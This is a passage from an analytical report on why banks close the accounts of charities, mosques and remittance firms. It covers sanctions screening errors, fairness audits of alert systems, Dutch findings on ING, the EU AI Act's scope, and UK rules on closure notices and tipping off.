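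Immigration policy is a newer source of pressure. FinCEN has ordered extra reporting from money transmitters near the Mexican border and in Minnesota, and its November 2026 proposal concerns the immigration status of business owners. A bank that closed a remittance firm's account because its owner's residence permit had expired would probably record the reason as missing documents. A researcher could look for the policy's effect by comparing closures before and after each new order, both in the area it covers and in similar places outside it. A rise only inside the area would suggest that the order, rather than the firms' behaviour, caused it.

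Terrorist designations can affect groups that are not on any list. In July 2025 Britain banned the protest group Palestine Action under terrorism law. Around the same time, according to The Guardian, two campaign groups with similar sympathies, Greater Manchester Friends of Palestine and the Scottish Palestine Solidarity Campaign, lost access to their bank accounts. The accounts were frozen, which does not establish that the banks dropped the groups permanently.

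The timing and the shared word "Palestine" suggest a name match, but it is at least as likely that the banks noticed payments or links between the groups, or that someone read the news and asked for a review. By edit distance, neither group's full name could score more than about 42 out of 100 against "Palestine Action", because both names are more than twice as long. Software that gave extra weight to the rare word might still have raised an alert. The alert records would show whether there was a name match, because a name alert contains the listed name and the score.

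Recent state and federal terrorist designations in the United States could also affect other groups. In November 2025 the governor of Texas declared the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights organisation, a terrorist organisation under state law. In January 2026 the federal government designated branches of the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon, which obliges banks to block those branches. Neither designation made it unlawful to serve an American mosque that critics associate with the Brotherhood, but a news search on the mosque's name might now return the word "terrorist". A mosque that blames a designation for its account closure would have a stronger case if the bank had cleared the same press stories before the designation and acted on them afterwards.

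### How often terrorists use nonprofits

Some account closures are justified. The Holy Land Foundation was once the largest Muslim charity in the United States, and in 2008 a Texas jury convicted it and five of its leaders of supporting Hamas. Prosecutors said it had sent about $12 million to local charity committees that Hamas controlled. They did not have to show that the money bought weapons, because giving a designated group even humanitarian support is a crime. It is therefore reasonable for a bank to ask who controls a charity's partner, as well as what the partner buys.

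Cases like this appear to be rare. Britain's 2020 national assessment agreed with France's, rating the terrorist financing risk in the sector as low overall, though higher for charities working near conflict zones. American regulators said in 2020 that the charitable sector as a whole does not present a uniform or unacceptably high risk. FATF's 2014 study collected 102 cases from 14 countries by asking governments for examples of abuse, so it can illustrate how abuse happens but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

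A rough calculation suggests that terrorist financing can explain only a small share of closures. The Charity Finance Group's 2024 survey implies that about 3.5% of Britain's 204,000 charities lose an account each year, or about 7,100 closures. If even a tenth of these were due to terrorist financing, British banks would be catching more than 700 charities involved in it every year, which is hard to reconcile with a low rating for terrorist financing risk. The closure rate may be too high because it comes from charities that chose to answer the survey, but it would have to be far too high to change this conclusion.

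Banks can reasonably object that assessments count only detected abuse, and that low figures may partly result from the checks themselves. Charities can also be involved in crimes other than terrorist financing. In Minnesota, prosecutors charged dozens of people connected with a nonprofit, Feeding Our Future, over the theft of about $250 million from federal child nutrition programmes. A jury convicted its founder in March 2025. A national rating for terrorist financing therefore does not justify dismissing a bank's evidence of fraud in a particular account.

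### Comparing customers on either side of the threshold

A bank could largely distinguish screening from other causes of closure using records it already has, by comparing customers who scored just below the alert threshold with customers who scored just above it. If the threshold is 85, customers scoring 84 and 86 should on average be about equally profitable, responsive to letters and likely to launder money, but the software sends only those scoring 86 to an analyst. If those scoring 86 lose their accounts much more often, the alert is the most likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

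In this invented example, a bank takes each customer's highest score between January and March and follows the accounts for a year. It closes 5 of the 500 accounts that scored 80 to 84 (1%) and 30 of the 500 that scored 85 to 89 (6%), a gap of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(0.01 × 0.99/500 + 0.06 × 0.94/500), or about 1.15 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 1.15, or about 2.7 to 7.3 points. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large. With the same rates but only 100 customers in each group, the interval would be about 0 to 10 points, and the bank could not rule out that alerts made no difference.

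The estimate needs two corrections. First, customers with higher scores may lose their accounts slightly more often even without alerts. If the closure rate rose by 0.1 percentage points for each extra point of score, the two groups, whose average scores are 5 points apart, would differ by 0.5 percentage points anyway, leaving 4.5 for the alert. Second, the score doesn't fully determine who is flagged. Another rule may flag a customer who scored 82, and a good-guys list may suppress an alert on one who scored 88. If 10% of the lower group and 90% of the upper group had alerts, the share with alerts would differ by 80 percentage points, and the original 5-point gap in closures would imply that an alert raises the closure rate by 5/0.8, or 6.25 percentage points.

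The comparison fails if customers can control whether they fall above or below the threshold. People who know about a £10,000 limit deposit £9,900, and those just below it then differ from those just above. A secret score is therefore safer than a published amount. The bank can count customers at each score, and an unusual cluster just under the threshold would suggest that some customers were avoiding it. It can also check that the two groups had similar incomes, ages and sectors before the alerts, and repeat the comparison at a score of 75, where nothing happens and no gap should appear.

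The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Jump in closures at the threshold? | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Screening errors | Yes | Whether an independent reviewer would have cleared the customer |
| Low profit | No, unless the cost of reviewing alerts tips the balance | Whether the closure paper counts that cost |
| Missing paperwork | Only if alerts prompt the requests | Dates of alerts and requests |
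| Reputation policy | No, because it applies to customers on both sides | Closures across the whole sector |
| Government pressure | No, if it concerns a named group or sector; yes, if it makes staff close flagged accounts | Closures before and after the official action |
| Real abuse | Yes, if alerts lead staff to it | Evidence in the file about where the money went |

A jump in closures at the threshold does not prove that the bank made mistakes, because alerts may have uncovered real crime that went unnoticed just below it. To tell the two apart, a reviewer must reread the closed files without knowing the customers' scores or faith. Suppose the reviewer finds good evidence of crime in 3 of the 30 closures above the threshold and in none of the 5 below. That leaves 27 closures without good evidence above the threshold and 5 below, so alerts led to about 22 extra such closures among 500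 customers, or 4.4%. Some of those customers may have refused to answer reasonable questions, and the reviewer should count them separately.

The result applies only to customers near the threshold. It provides little evidence about a relief charity that scores 99 every month, and none about a bank that closes every account connected with Yemen. A bank can repeat the comparison at other boundaries, such as the one between medium and high risk ratings. Larkfield's payments to Sudan raised its rating from 2.2 to 2.8, past the boundary at 2.5. Customers rated 2.4 and 2.6 make a fair comparison if there are enough of them.

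If an alert raised the chance of closure by the same amount for every kind of customer, the bank could also estimate how much alerts contribute to differences between groups. If that amount were 5 percentage points and the bank flagged 40% of its mosques and 10% of its sports clubs, alerts would add 2 points to the mosques' closure rate and 0.5 to the clubs'. Any difference beyond those 1.5 points would need another explanation, perhaps a policy or the cost of due diligence.

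Few banks have enough charities near any one threshold to support a study using only their own data, so a regulator would have to pool data from several banks. The basic comparison requires each customer's score, the date of any alert and whether the account closed. The OCC could request these three items from the nine banks, and they would take far less time to review than 420,000 pages.

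## How to audit a bank's screening for unfair treatment

Comparing customers on either side of a threshold can show that alerts lead to closures, but not whether the bank flags different kinds of customer fairly. Suppose Larkfield's bank flags 40% of its mosques and 10% of its sports clubs. The gap could reflect real risk, a rule that treats Ramadan giving as a sign of laundering, or software that flags Arabic names. An audit for unfair treatment tries to find out which. The auditors define the groups to compare, collect each customer's scores, alerts, outcomes and closures, choose measures, run tests, and report to someone with the power to change the system.

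### Defining the groups

Auditors should choose which groups of customers to compare before they look at any results, because a bank that tries enough groupings will find one that makes it look fair. Grouping by activity is easy, since a bank's file normally shows whether a customer is an aid charity or a remittance business. Grouping by religion or origin is harder, because data protection law in the EU and Britain gives special protection to information about a person's beliefs or ethnic origin, and banks are wary of recording it. A charity's faith has no such protection because a charity is not a person, but a list of a mosque's trustees reveals something about each trustee's beliefs.

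Public records can fill part of the gap. The charity register for England and Wales lists each charity's purposes and the countries where it works, and a charity's governing document often names a faith. Neither shows that a relief charity with a secular name has mostly Muslim donors. The auditors could guess from the trustees' names or ask the charities, but worried charities may not answer.

When auditors put customers in the wrong group, the gap between groups usually looks smaller than it is. Suppose a bank wrongly flags 10% of its 1,000 Muslim charities and 5% of its 9,000 others. The auditors' method recognises 80% of the Muslim charities and mislabels 5% of the others as Muslim. Their "Muslim" group then has 800 + 450 = 1,250 charities, with about 103 false alerts, or 8.2%. The other group has a rate of 5.1%. The audit therefore finds a gap of 1.6 to one, when the true gap is two to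 one.

When auditing sanctions screening, it may be better to group customers by the origin of their names than by religion, because the software compares names, not religions. An Egyptian Christian charity and a mosque can have trustees with very similar names, and both would get the same false matches.

Some developers leave sensitive fields out of their models. The money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* excludes gender and ethnicity but uses age, country of domicile and the places where money goes. Its builders accept that these could stand in for the missing fields and want regular monitoring. Whoever does the monitoring needs to know which group each customer belongs to. A separate team or an outside body could hold this information and keep it from the people who build the models and review the alerts.

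The auditors also need records of applicants whom the bank refused. Daily Sabah's *Muslims face structural discrimination by Dutch banks, institutions* reports that a Dutch Muslim rights foundation tried to open an account at Regiobank, which replied that religious organisations did not fit its target group. A bank that applied such a policy consistently would have no religious organisations as customers to flag, so an audit of its alerts would find nothing wrong.

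### An invented audit

The basic data set has one row per customer, showing the highest score, every alert with its date and the rule behind it, the reviewer's decision, any payments held and for how long, and whether the account closed and why. Auditors also need the dates of any change in software or threshold, since a year's figures may combine results from two systems.

In an invented example, a bank has 2,000 overseas-aid charities and 20,000 other charities as customers. In one year its software flags 400 charities in each group, and reviewers confirm wrongdoing in four of each 400.

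| | Overseas-aid charities | Other charities |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Confirmed | 4 | 4 |
| Precision | 4/400 = 1% | 4/400 = 1% |
| Confirmed cases among all customers | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| False positive rate | 396/1,996 = 19.8% | 396/19,996 = 2.0% |

The bank can correctly say that its alerts are equally accurate for both groups, since one in a hundred is right in each. An aid charity can also correctly say that an innocent organisation of its kind is ten times as likely to be flagged, because the same number of false alerts falls on a group one-tenth the size.

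No adjustment of thresholds would reconcile the two measures without a cost. The false positive rate depends on three quantities:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate

Here p is the share of customers who are wrongdoers, and the detection rate is the share of those wrongdoers whom the software flags. With precision at 1%, the middle term is 99 in both groups. The first term is 0.002/0.998 for aid charities and 0.0002/0.9998 for the others, so if the software flags every wrongdoer (a detection rate of 1), the false positive rates are 19.8% and 2.0%. When the share of wrongdoers differs between groups but precision and detection are the same, the false positive rates must differ unless the software makes no false alerts. This became well known in 2016, during an argument over software that American courts used to predict reoffending.

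The bank could make both measures equal if it stopped trying to detect wrongdoers at the same rate in both groups. It would raise the threshold for aid charities until it caught only a tenth of the wrongdoers among them, which would lower their false positive rate to 2% and leave precision at 1%. It could also equalise the false positive rates by flagging 20% of the other charities, but that would add more than 3,500 false alerts without helping any aid charity.

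An audit should begin with the false positive rate, because it measures the burden on innocent customers. The bank can then cite equal precision as part of its justification, but the strength of that justification depends on whether aid charities really have ten times the rate of wrongdoing.

### How sure the confirmed rates are

With only four cases confirmed out of 400 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.5%, so the audit could miss a severalfold difference in precision between the groups. The false positive rate is far more certain, at 18–22% for the aid charities and 1.8–2.2% for the others. An auditor can therefore measure the burden on each group quite precisely but will know little about whether the risk justifies it.

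Reviewers also investigated only flagged customers, which left out 1,600 aid charities and 19,600 other charities. If 36 of those 19,600 were wrongdoers and none of the 1,600 were, the full group of other charities would have 40 wrongdoers, or 0.2%, the same rate as the aid charities. The software would then be flagging every wrongdoer among the aid charities but only one in ten among the rest. Because models are trained on past reports, next year's version would probably flag the same kinds of customers again.

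The bank can test this by reviewing a random sample of unflagged customers. If 36 of the 19,600 were wrongdoers, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − 36/19,600)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 1,630 reviews. At an hour each, that is roughly one person's working year. Finding none in a sample that size would be good evidence that the groups differ, provided reviewers can recognise wrongdoing. The false positive rates would barely change in either case, since 36 customers are a tiny part of 19,600.

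A confirmed alert is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, since it often means only that the bank filed a suspicious activity report. If reviewers report aid charities more readily than other customers, alerts about those charities will look more accurate than they are. Rereading a sample of files with the names and sectors removed would show whether reviewers apply the same standard to both.

Unfair treatment can also begin after the alert. Suppose that 20 of the 396 wrongly flagged aid charities (5%) lose their accounts because of the alert, as do 8 of the 396 other wrongly flagged customers (2%). Among all innocent customers, 1.0% of aid charities and 0.04% of the others then lose an account this way, a ratio of 25 to one. Innocent aid charities are ten times as likely to be flagged, and 2.5 times as likely to lose their accounts once flagged. Better software would not change the second difference,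 because it comes from how staff handle the alerts.

Some of the tenfold gap probably exists because aid charities make more payments to riskier places. Repeating the calculation among charities with similar income, payments and countries would show how much of the gap remains.

### Paired tests with matched names

A paired test changes one detail and leaves everything else the same. Auditors create two test payments with the same amount, bank, country and reference, but give one payee an English name and the other an Arabic name. They run both through a copy of the bank's system and compare the results. The names should be equally common in their own languages and have the same number of words, or the test may measure how rare or how long a name is.

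Suppose the auditors run 1,000 pairs in which neither person is on any list. The software stops both payments in 5 pairs, only the Arabic-named one in 60, only the English-named one in 10, and neither in 925. It therefore wrongly stops 6.5% of the payments with Arabic names and 1.5% of those with English names. To test whether this gap could be chance, the auditors look at the 70 pairs with different outcomes. If the name made no difference, these would split about 35 to 35, and a split as uneven as 60 to 10 would happen far less than once in a million such tests.

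Some difference between groups is almost unavoidable in sanctions screening. Van Praag (2024) points out that names like Klaas Bakker and Piet Jansen do not appear on the sanctions lists, while Amir Abdullah and Saleh Mohammed do. It is therefore more useful to measure how large the gap is and how far the bank can narrow it. The auditors can add listed names to the test in various spellings, then change a setting and rerun it. If ignoring a lone surname in a payment's free-text reference removes most of the false stops and misses no listed person, the bank has little reason to keep the old setting.

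Nothing similar justifies letting a customer's name affect transaction monitoring. A tester could copy a year of the Larkfield mosque's transactions, including its surge of donations and its Monday cash deposits, into an invented cricket club's account. If the rules flag only the mosque, its name or sector is responsible.

Auditors can use the same method to test analysts and language models. Two teams of analysts could receive cases that are identical except that one is about a mosque and the other about a choir, with nobody seeing both. A language model that writes explanations of alerts is easier to test, because auditors can swap a word in thousands of cases. The builders of the money-mule system acknowledge that such explanations may influence analysts. They tell the model to cite only evidence from the case, and people periodically check its text for discriminatory framing. Paired cases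 would make that check more systematic.

The closest real exercise was run by the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB, unrelated to the Norwegian bank DNB). In 2025 it ran test data through the sanctions screening systems of 59 institutions, including 21 banks, and 15 of them are making repairs, according to DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026). DNB was checking whether the systems were effective and efficient. A supervisor that already sends test payments through dozens of systems could add matched names with little extra work.

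A system can pass a paired test and still treat groups unequally. The software might flag both the mosque and the imaginary cricket club, but real cricket clubs don't receive £54,000 in 30 days. Mosques would still get more alerts, because their ordinary behaviour sets off the rules.

### Separating country from behaviour

Multerer and colleagues try to measure both the direct and indirect effects of a customer's country on alerts. The effect is direct when the model reacts to the country itself, and indirect when country affects how people use their accounts and the model reacts to that behaviour.

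Their method estimates what a trained model would do in situations that never happened. Suppose a model flags 2% of payments when all of them come from country A. The researchers change the country to B but leave behaviour as it would be in A, and the model flags 3%. Then they also change behaviour to what they would expect in B, and it flags 7%. The total effect is 5 percentage points, of which 1 is direct and 4 are indirect, through behaviour. They generally consider a direct effect unacceptable unless it is negligible, and think an indirect one may be acceptable.

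Banks don't publish their transactions, so the researchers used a simulated data set of 5,078,345 payments between about 515,000 accounts over 18 days. Laundering made up 5,177 of the payments, or 0.1%. The data had no customer information, so the researchers made their own. They worked out each account's country from its bank's name or, if that didn't work, from the currency the bank used most. They measured behaviour by combining the number and value of an account's payments into one figure.

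They trained three models with and without this extra information. XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, is the kind of model a single bank might use. The other two, GIN and PNA, are neural networks that also learn from who pays whom.

| Model | F1 without the extra data | F1 with it | Direct effect of country, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.53 to 0.43 |
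| GIN | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.79 to 5.90 |
| PNA | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.14 to 0.46 |

The last column covers 21 countries and expresses each effect as a multiple of the model's flagging rate when every payment comes from the United States. A value of 0.5 means the model flags payments 50% more often than that. GIN, which gained the most from the extra data, also relied most directly on country. For XGBoost, the typical direct effect was close to zero and the typical indirect effect was 0.51, so country affected flagging almost entirely through behaviour.

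GIN's largest country effect, 5.90, was for a country where 0.45% of the simulated payments were laundering, compared with about 0.1% in most others. The model had learned a pattern created by the simulation and by how the researchers assigned countries, so the country results are not evidence about real countries.

The US flagging rates that Multerer and colleagues give, 0.248 for XGBoost, 0.093 for GIN and 0.035 for PNA, make sense only as percentages. If XGBoost flagged 24.8% of payments when only 0.1% were laundering, at most 0.4% of its alerts could be right, but its reported precision is 14%. By the same calculation, precision could be at most 1.1% for GIN and 2.9% for PNA, but the reported figures are 39% and 60%. Read as percentages, the XGBoost and GIN rates are about the size implied by the models' precision and detection rates, roughly 0.2% and 0.12%. PNA's rate is still low, at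 0.035% against an implied 0.1%, perhaps because it describes a hypothetical world in which every payment is American.

Because alerts are rare, even a small percentage of changed outcomes can be large relative to the number of alerts. Setting every sender's country to the United States changed the outcome for only 0.14–0.21% of payments, which the researchers call a sign of stability. But GIN probably flagged about 0.12% of payments originally, so 0.21% is more changes than it had alerts. The share of alerts that would disappear matters more to a customer than the share of all payments affected.

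The division into direct and indirect effects also depends on assumptions. The method assumes that a payment's country does not affect its currency, although the two usually go together, so neither effect includes any influence that country has through currency. Multerer and colleagues acknowledge that other features probably depend on country too.

For a mosque, the bigger difficulty is that screening may be unfair indirectly, through the mosque's behaviour. An audit method that presumes behaviour is a legitimate signal could approve a rule that flags every mosque in the country for its surge in donations during Ramadan or its Monday cash deposits. Auditors would still have to check whether each kind of behaviour predicts crime within the group that shows it.

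### What Dutch inquiries have found

The Netherlands has looked into discrimination by banks more thoroughly than most countries. In July 2024 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings on discrimination are not legally binding, decided two complaints against the bank ING. The Human Rights Board's *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024) describes both. In one case, a man transferred €100 to his ING account from his account at another bank, with his brother's Arabic-sounding surname in the description. ING blocked the payment and asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth. It did the same with a second transfer. In the other case, ING repeatedly blocked a woman's payments because the descriptions contained her husband's name, and asked her for the same details each time, despite its policy of asking once.

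The Institute found no direct discrimination, since ING did not select people for having foreign names. The bank's software looked for partial matches with the European sanctions lists. Most people on those lists have non-Dutch names, so people with such names were stopped more often, which is indirect discrimination unless the bank can justify it. ING argued that regulators would punish it severely for letting even one forbidden payment through, and that investigating every match before asking the customer would be unworkable. The Institute accepted that the aim was legitimate but ruled that the harm to people of non-Dutch origin was disproportionate, partly because ING never properly explained the checks to them.

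These two cases show that an equality body may find discrimination even where a bank has applied one neutral rule to everyone, but they do not show how often ING's software made such errors. In NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks*, the banks' spokeswoman defended the checks, saying that they take no account of ethnicity or religion and that the lists of high-risk countries come from the European Commission and FATF. Rabin Baldewsingh, the national coordinator against discrimination and racism, replied that discrimination need not be intended. A paired test of account monitoring might support the banks while the false positive rates supported Baldewsingh.

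ING then examined its own work and reported in a letter to customers (ING, 2025) that the discrimination they experienced was mainly linked to ethnic background or nationality, and mostly arose in legally required checks against financial crime. It largely blamed the way it had carried out the law. The bank apologised for asking for information it already had and for overlooking customs such as the use of cash during religious holidays. It now has a dedicated team for religious institutions. That team should recognise cases like Larkfield's cash alerts, but the letter includes no figures on whether alerts on mosques have fallen.

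Surveys can measure how many customers say they have experienced discrimination. Hollander and van Werkhooven (2025), in *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen*, surveyed 4,643 people for the Dutch finance ministry. Of those who had dealt with a bank or payment firm in the past two years, 4.9% said they had experienced discrimination, down from 6.5% in 2024. The share fell from 14% to 9% among people with a non-European migration background, and was 4% among those with no migration background. The most common complaint was excessive checking. In DutchNews.nl's *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025), a man says his Russian wife had to explain her "relationship" with a supermarket.

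The survey records perceived discrimination, and respondents named age and money as grounds more often than origin. None of its four age groups has a rate above 4%, which is hard to reconcile with the total of 4.9%, although the figures by migration background do fit. Press reports that one in ten people had experienced discrimination in 2024 include the 3.2% who only thought they might have. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights makes the same mistake by counting all 264 of those respondents as having experienced it. The survey covers individuals, so it gives no rate for mosques or charities.

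### Who should do the audit

A bank's own auditors can see every score and every file, but their employer may not welcome what they find. DNB's *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan* (2025) covers 26 banks and 13 payment firms. Most of the banks had assessed the risk of discrimination in their checks, but slightly fewer than half took no measures as a result. Fewer than a third had included discrimination in their internal audits or planned to. None of the payment firms had done a risk assessment, although most of them excluded or restricted some groups of customers.

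DNB identified indirect discrimination as the most widespread weakness. Many banks judged the risk partly by how much a process relied on staff judgement, and treated automated processes as safer. DNB objected that algorithms can also be biased, depending on their design and data. A bank that overlooks this will have its auditors listen to phone calls but not check the alert rules. Some banks also wrongly assumed that excluding customers under AML law could never be discriminatory.

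Complaints are a poor guide to where to look. Ten of the 13 payment firms had received none about discrimination, which DNB thought might mean that customers found it hard to complain. In a study by the Dutch banking association of its own members (NVB, 2024), banks said that perceived discrimination differs from actual discrimination. That is true, but a bank can't tell them apart without rates by group.

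Supervisors can demand data from every bank and compare the results. Neither of the two Dutch financial supervisors is responsible for enforcing equality law, and both have mostly examined how banks organise themselves. The conduct regulator, the AFM, asked five banks to grade their own work against five expectations, then checked the grades against documents and office visits. Its *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026) explains that discrimination is hard to detect because few people affected complain and there are few objective yardsticks. The method encourages banks to evaluate the effects of their policies but lets them choose the measures, so a bank could get the top grade without calculating a false positive rate by group.

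Outside researchers are the most independent auditors but have the least information. Nahimana and Gaba could not compare groups because their public data set contains no details about who the customers are, and Multerer and colleagues had to use invented countries. Secrecy rules also usually keep suspicious activity reports from outsiders. An equality body can rule on whether a bank broke the law, but it normally waits for a complaint.

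It would be sensible for the supervisor to set the groups and measures, the bank to calculate the figures, and outsiders to repeat the calculations on a sample with the names removed. The public report should give the number of customers in each group, the percentages, the confidence intervals, what the bank counted as confirmed, and which settings it will change and by when. A bank can publish false positive rates without revealing thresholds useful to criminals. It should merge very small groups, since a table showing one report among three mosques in a town could tip off the customer.

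### What the EU AI Act requires

DNB lists the EU's AI Act among the laws that put strict requirements on banks' use of AI. The Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for bias, keep records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. The list of high-risk uses includes judging whether an individual is creditworthy but excludes detecting financial fraud. It does not mention money-laundering monitoring or sanctions screening by banks. Under the Act's preamble, systems that financial intelligence units use for administrative analysis under AML law also fall outside the law-enforcement category.

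On the most natural reading, a bank's transaction monitoring is not high-risk, and the Act does not require a bias audit of it. A charity has even less protection under the Act, because the credit category covers only individuals. The four simple rules at Larkfield's bank may not count as AI, since the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If a bank used the same model to decide on personal loans, the high-risk rules would apply to that use.

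The Act also requires some organisations to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them. Among private companies, this mainly covers those that provide public services, score people's credit or price life and health insurance, so screening for crime again falls outside. Developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as religion, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, which could make it easier to group customers. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

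Equality law applies to screening software, whether it uses hand-written rules or a neural network. ING lost its two cases without anyone having to decide whether its name matching was AI. Equality law does not usually require a private bank to audit itself, but a bank that has never compared its false positive rates will find it hard to show that its checks are proportionate.

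## Notice, reasons and appeal after a closure

An audit may improve a bank's screening of future customers, but it does not help a charity that has already lost its account. That charity needs to challenge the decision, which is hard to do without knowing the reason. If the bank tells Larkfield's treasurer that it closed the mosque's account because the Port Sudan clinic's registration never arrived, the treasurer can send it. A letter saying only that the mosque falls outside the bank's risk appetite leaves the treasurer to guess. Banks often reply that the law on tipping off prevents them from saying more. This is sometimes true, but the law requires much less secrecy than many closure letters imply.

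### What a bank has to keep secret

Section 333A of Britain's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* makes it an offence for someone in a regulated business, such as a bank, to reveal that anyone has reported information to the police, the tax authority, the National Crime Agency or the business's own "nominated officer", who receives staff reports. Revealing that a money laundering investigation is under way or under consideration is also an offence. Both offences apply only if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation, and both carry up to two years in prison. A person who did not know or suspect that the disclosure was likely to do this commits no offence, according to *Anti money laundering tipping off*, guidance from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. The Terrorism Act 2000 contains a similar offence for terrorist financing.

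A bank has to keep a report of suspicious activity and any resulting investigation secret, but it can still give a charity other reasons for closing its account. It can say that a trustee's passport has expired, that it no longer serves organisations that pay partners in Yemen, or that its software confused the Nejma Relief Society with the Najm Relief Society. It needs to take more care when a report concerns the same facts. For example, a letter calling the charity's payment to Port Sudan suspicious could let the treasurer work out that someone had reported it.

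A case before the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman shows how giving a customer a reason can help correct a bank's mistake. NatWest had told a private customer only that his accounts fell outside its limits. When he questioned this, a member of staff told him on 23 June that the bank could no longer serve people living in a certain high-risk country. He replied that he had sent money there but did not live there. By 27 June the bank had apologised for assuming that he did, and explained that a large payment to the country had put a high-risk marker on his account.

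A bank's silence can also suggest that it has reported a customer. Santander froze a struck-off solicitor's account, took over a month to answer his questions, and then said it could not explain. The judge had "little doubt" that the bank had made suspicious activity reports, according to Legal Futures' *Court refuses to unfreeze struck-off solicitor's 'client account'*.

Suppose a bank closes 100 accounts, 20 of them after filing suspicious activity reports. If it explains only the other 80 closures, the 20 customers who hear nothing can infer that they were reported. If it explains none, customers can infer little from the silence, but the 80 lose the chance to correct a mistake. The better policy is to give all 100 a true reason based on ordinary facts, such as missing papers, the countries they send money to or the cost of checks, without mentioning the reports. This policy fails only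 where the bank has no reason apart from the suspicion itself.

### The British rules since April 2026

Britain has moved some way towards such a policy. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* cover open-ended contracts for payment services, including ordinary current accounts, made on or after 28 April 2026. A bank that wants to end one must give at least 90 days' notice and an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand why. The notice must also explain how to complain to the bank and mention any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free service that settles disputes between financial firms and customers.

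Previously a bank could close an account with only two months' notice and without giving reasons. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) says that two months was too short for some customers to find another provider and that customers were unlikely to understand why they had lost their accounts. In May 2026 the FCA updated its guidance to cover the change, according to its *Electronic money and payment services*.

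The bank need not give notice, or therefore reasons, in five situations:

- It has to carry out customer due diligence and cannot complete it.
- It has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with a serious crime, a term that includes money laundering.
- It reasonably believes that the customer, while supplying goods or services to others, has done something likely to involve an offence, and has used the account in connection with it.
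- The FCA, the Treasury or a Secretary of State requires the closure.
- Immigration law requires the closure.

A bank can shorten the notice if a customer has harassed staff, or if it would have refused the account had the customer not given incorrect information, but it must still give reasons. Where the duty to explain conflicts with another law, the other law prevails "to the extent of the conflict". A bank that has filed a report should therefore leave out only the reasons that would tip the customer off.

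For charities, the exception for incomplete due diligence matters most, because volunteers often struggle to produce the documents a bank wants. The exception is odd because missing documents are the easiest reason to disclose and the easiest problem for the customer to fix. A careful bank would give notice even though it doesn't have to.

The exception for suspected crime was narrower in an earlier draft, which required reasonable belief. Banks objected that this would be too hard to meet, and the Treasury lowered the test to reasonable grounds to suspect. As worded, the test still requires more than sincere suspicion, so a bank could suspect a customer and report it, yet lack sufficient grounds to close the account without notice. The exceptions may also reveal a bank's suspicions, since a charity with its papers in order that loses its account without notice can guess that the bank suspects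 a crime.

DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) notes that no exception covers closures for reputational reasons. A bank that closes a mosque's account over an old press story must give 90 days' notice and state that reason, provided the contract is recent enough.

#### Who is left out

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 let a bank and a business customer agree that these protections will not apply. Individuals, very small firms and charities with an income below £1 million cannot give them up. A large aid charity or a remittance business with a few dozen staff may therefore find an opt-out in its contract. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises payment companies, describes opting out as "the most obvious method of diminishing the impact" of the new rules.

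Remittance businesses have a separate protection that Dahabshiil lacked in 2013. Regulation 105 of the 2017 Regulations requires banks to give payment firms access to accounts on an objective, proportionate and non-discriminatory basis. A bank that refuses must give its reasons to the FCA, but the remittance business may never see them.

Contracts made before 28 April 2026 stay under the old rules. Larkfield has been with the same bank for years, so it could still lose its account on two months' notice without an explanation. The new protection will spread slowly. If, hypothetically, 5% of charities opened a new account each year, about 23% would have it after five years and 40% after ten.

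The 2025 changes to the rules on refusals apply only to basic bank accounts for individuals, so they do not help a charity when a bank refuses to open an account for it.

### One closure, day by day

Suppose Aldermoor opened its current account on 1 June 2026, with the bank that accepted it after its old one dropped it. On Monday 10 May 2027 the software flags a payment to Taiz. An analyst holds the money and sends the NCA a report, which gives the bank a defence if the money turns out to be criminal. The bank cannot mention the report, but it can ask the treasurer what the payment is for. According to JD Supra's *Barrister wins right to see his bank's suspicious activity reports*, a bank may unfreeze the money if it hears of no refusal from the NCA within seven working days. That period ends on 19 May without a refusal, and the bank releases the payment.

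The bank nevertheless decides that payments to Yemen take up too much staff time. On Monday 7 June it sends Aldermoor a notice, so the earliest closing date is 5 September. The new rule probably requires a more specific reason than that the charity is "outside our risk appetite". It would probably be enough to say that the bank no longer serves charities that regularly pay partners in Yemen, because it has to check each payment by hand. The notice can leave out the report without misleading anyone, because the bank is closing the account to save staff time.

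Aldermoor complains on Friday 11 June and offers to pay for the extra checks. Banks normally have 15 business days to answer a complaint about payment services, and the bank rejects this one on 2 July. Aldermoor goes to the ombudsman on Monday 5 July, 62 days before the account closes. It can do this if its income is below £6.5 million. The rules do not require the bank to keep the account open while the ombudsman decides, so Aldermoor has to look for another bank at the same time.

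Small changes to the facts make a large difference:

| If, on 7 June 2027... | Earliest closure | Must the bank explain? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank is closing for cost, and the contract dates from June 2026 | 5 September | Yes, specifically |
| The contract dates from 2019 | 7 August | No |
| The bank cannot complete its checks on the trustees | 7 June | No |
| The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect terrorist financing or laundering | 7 June | No |
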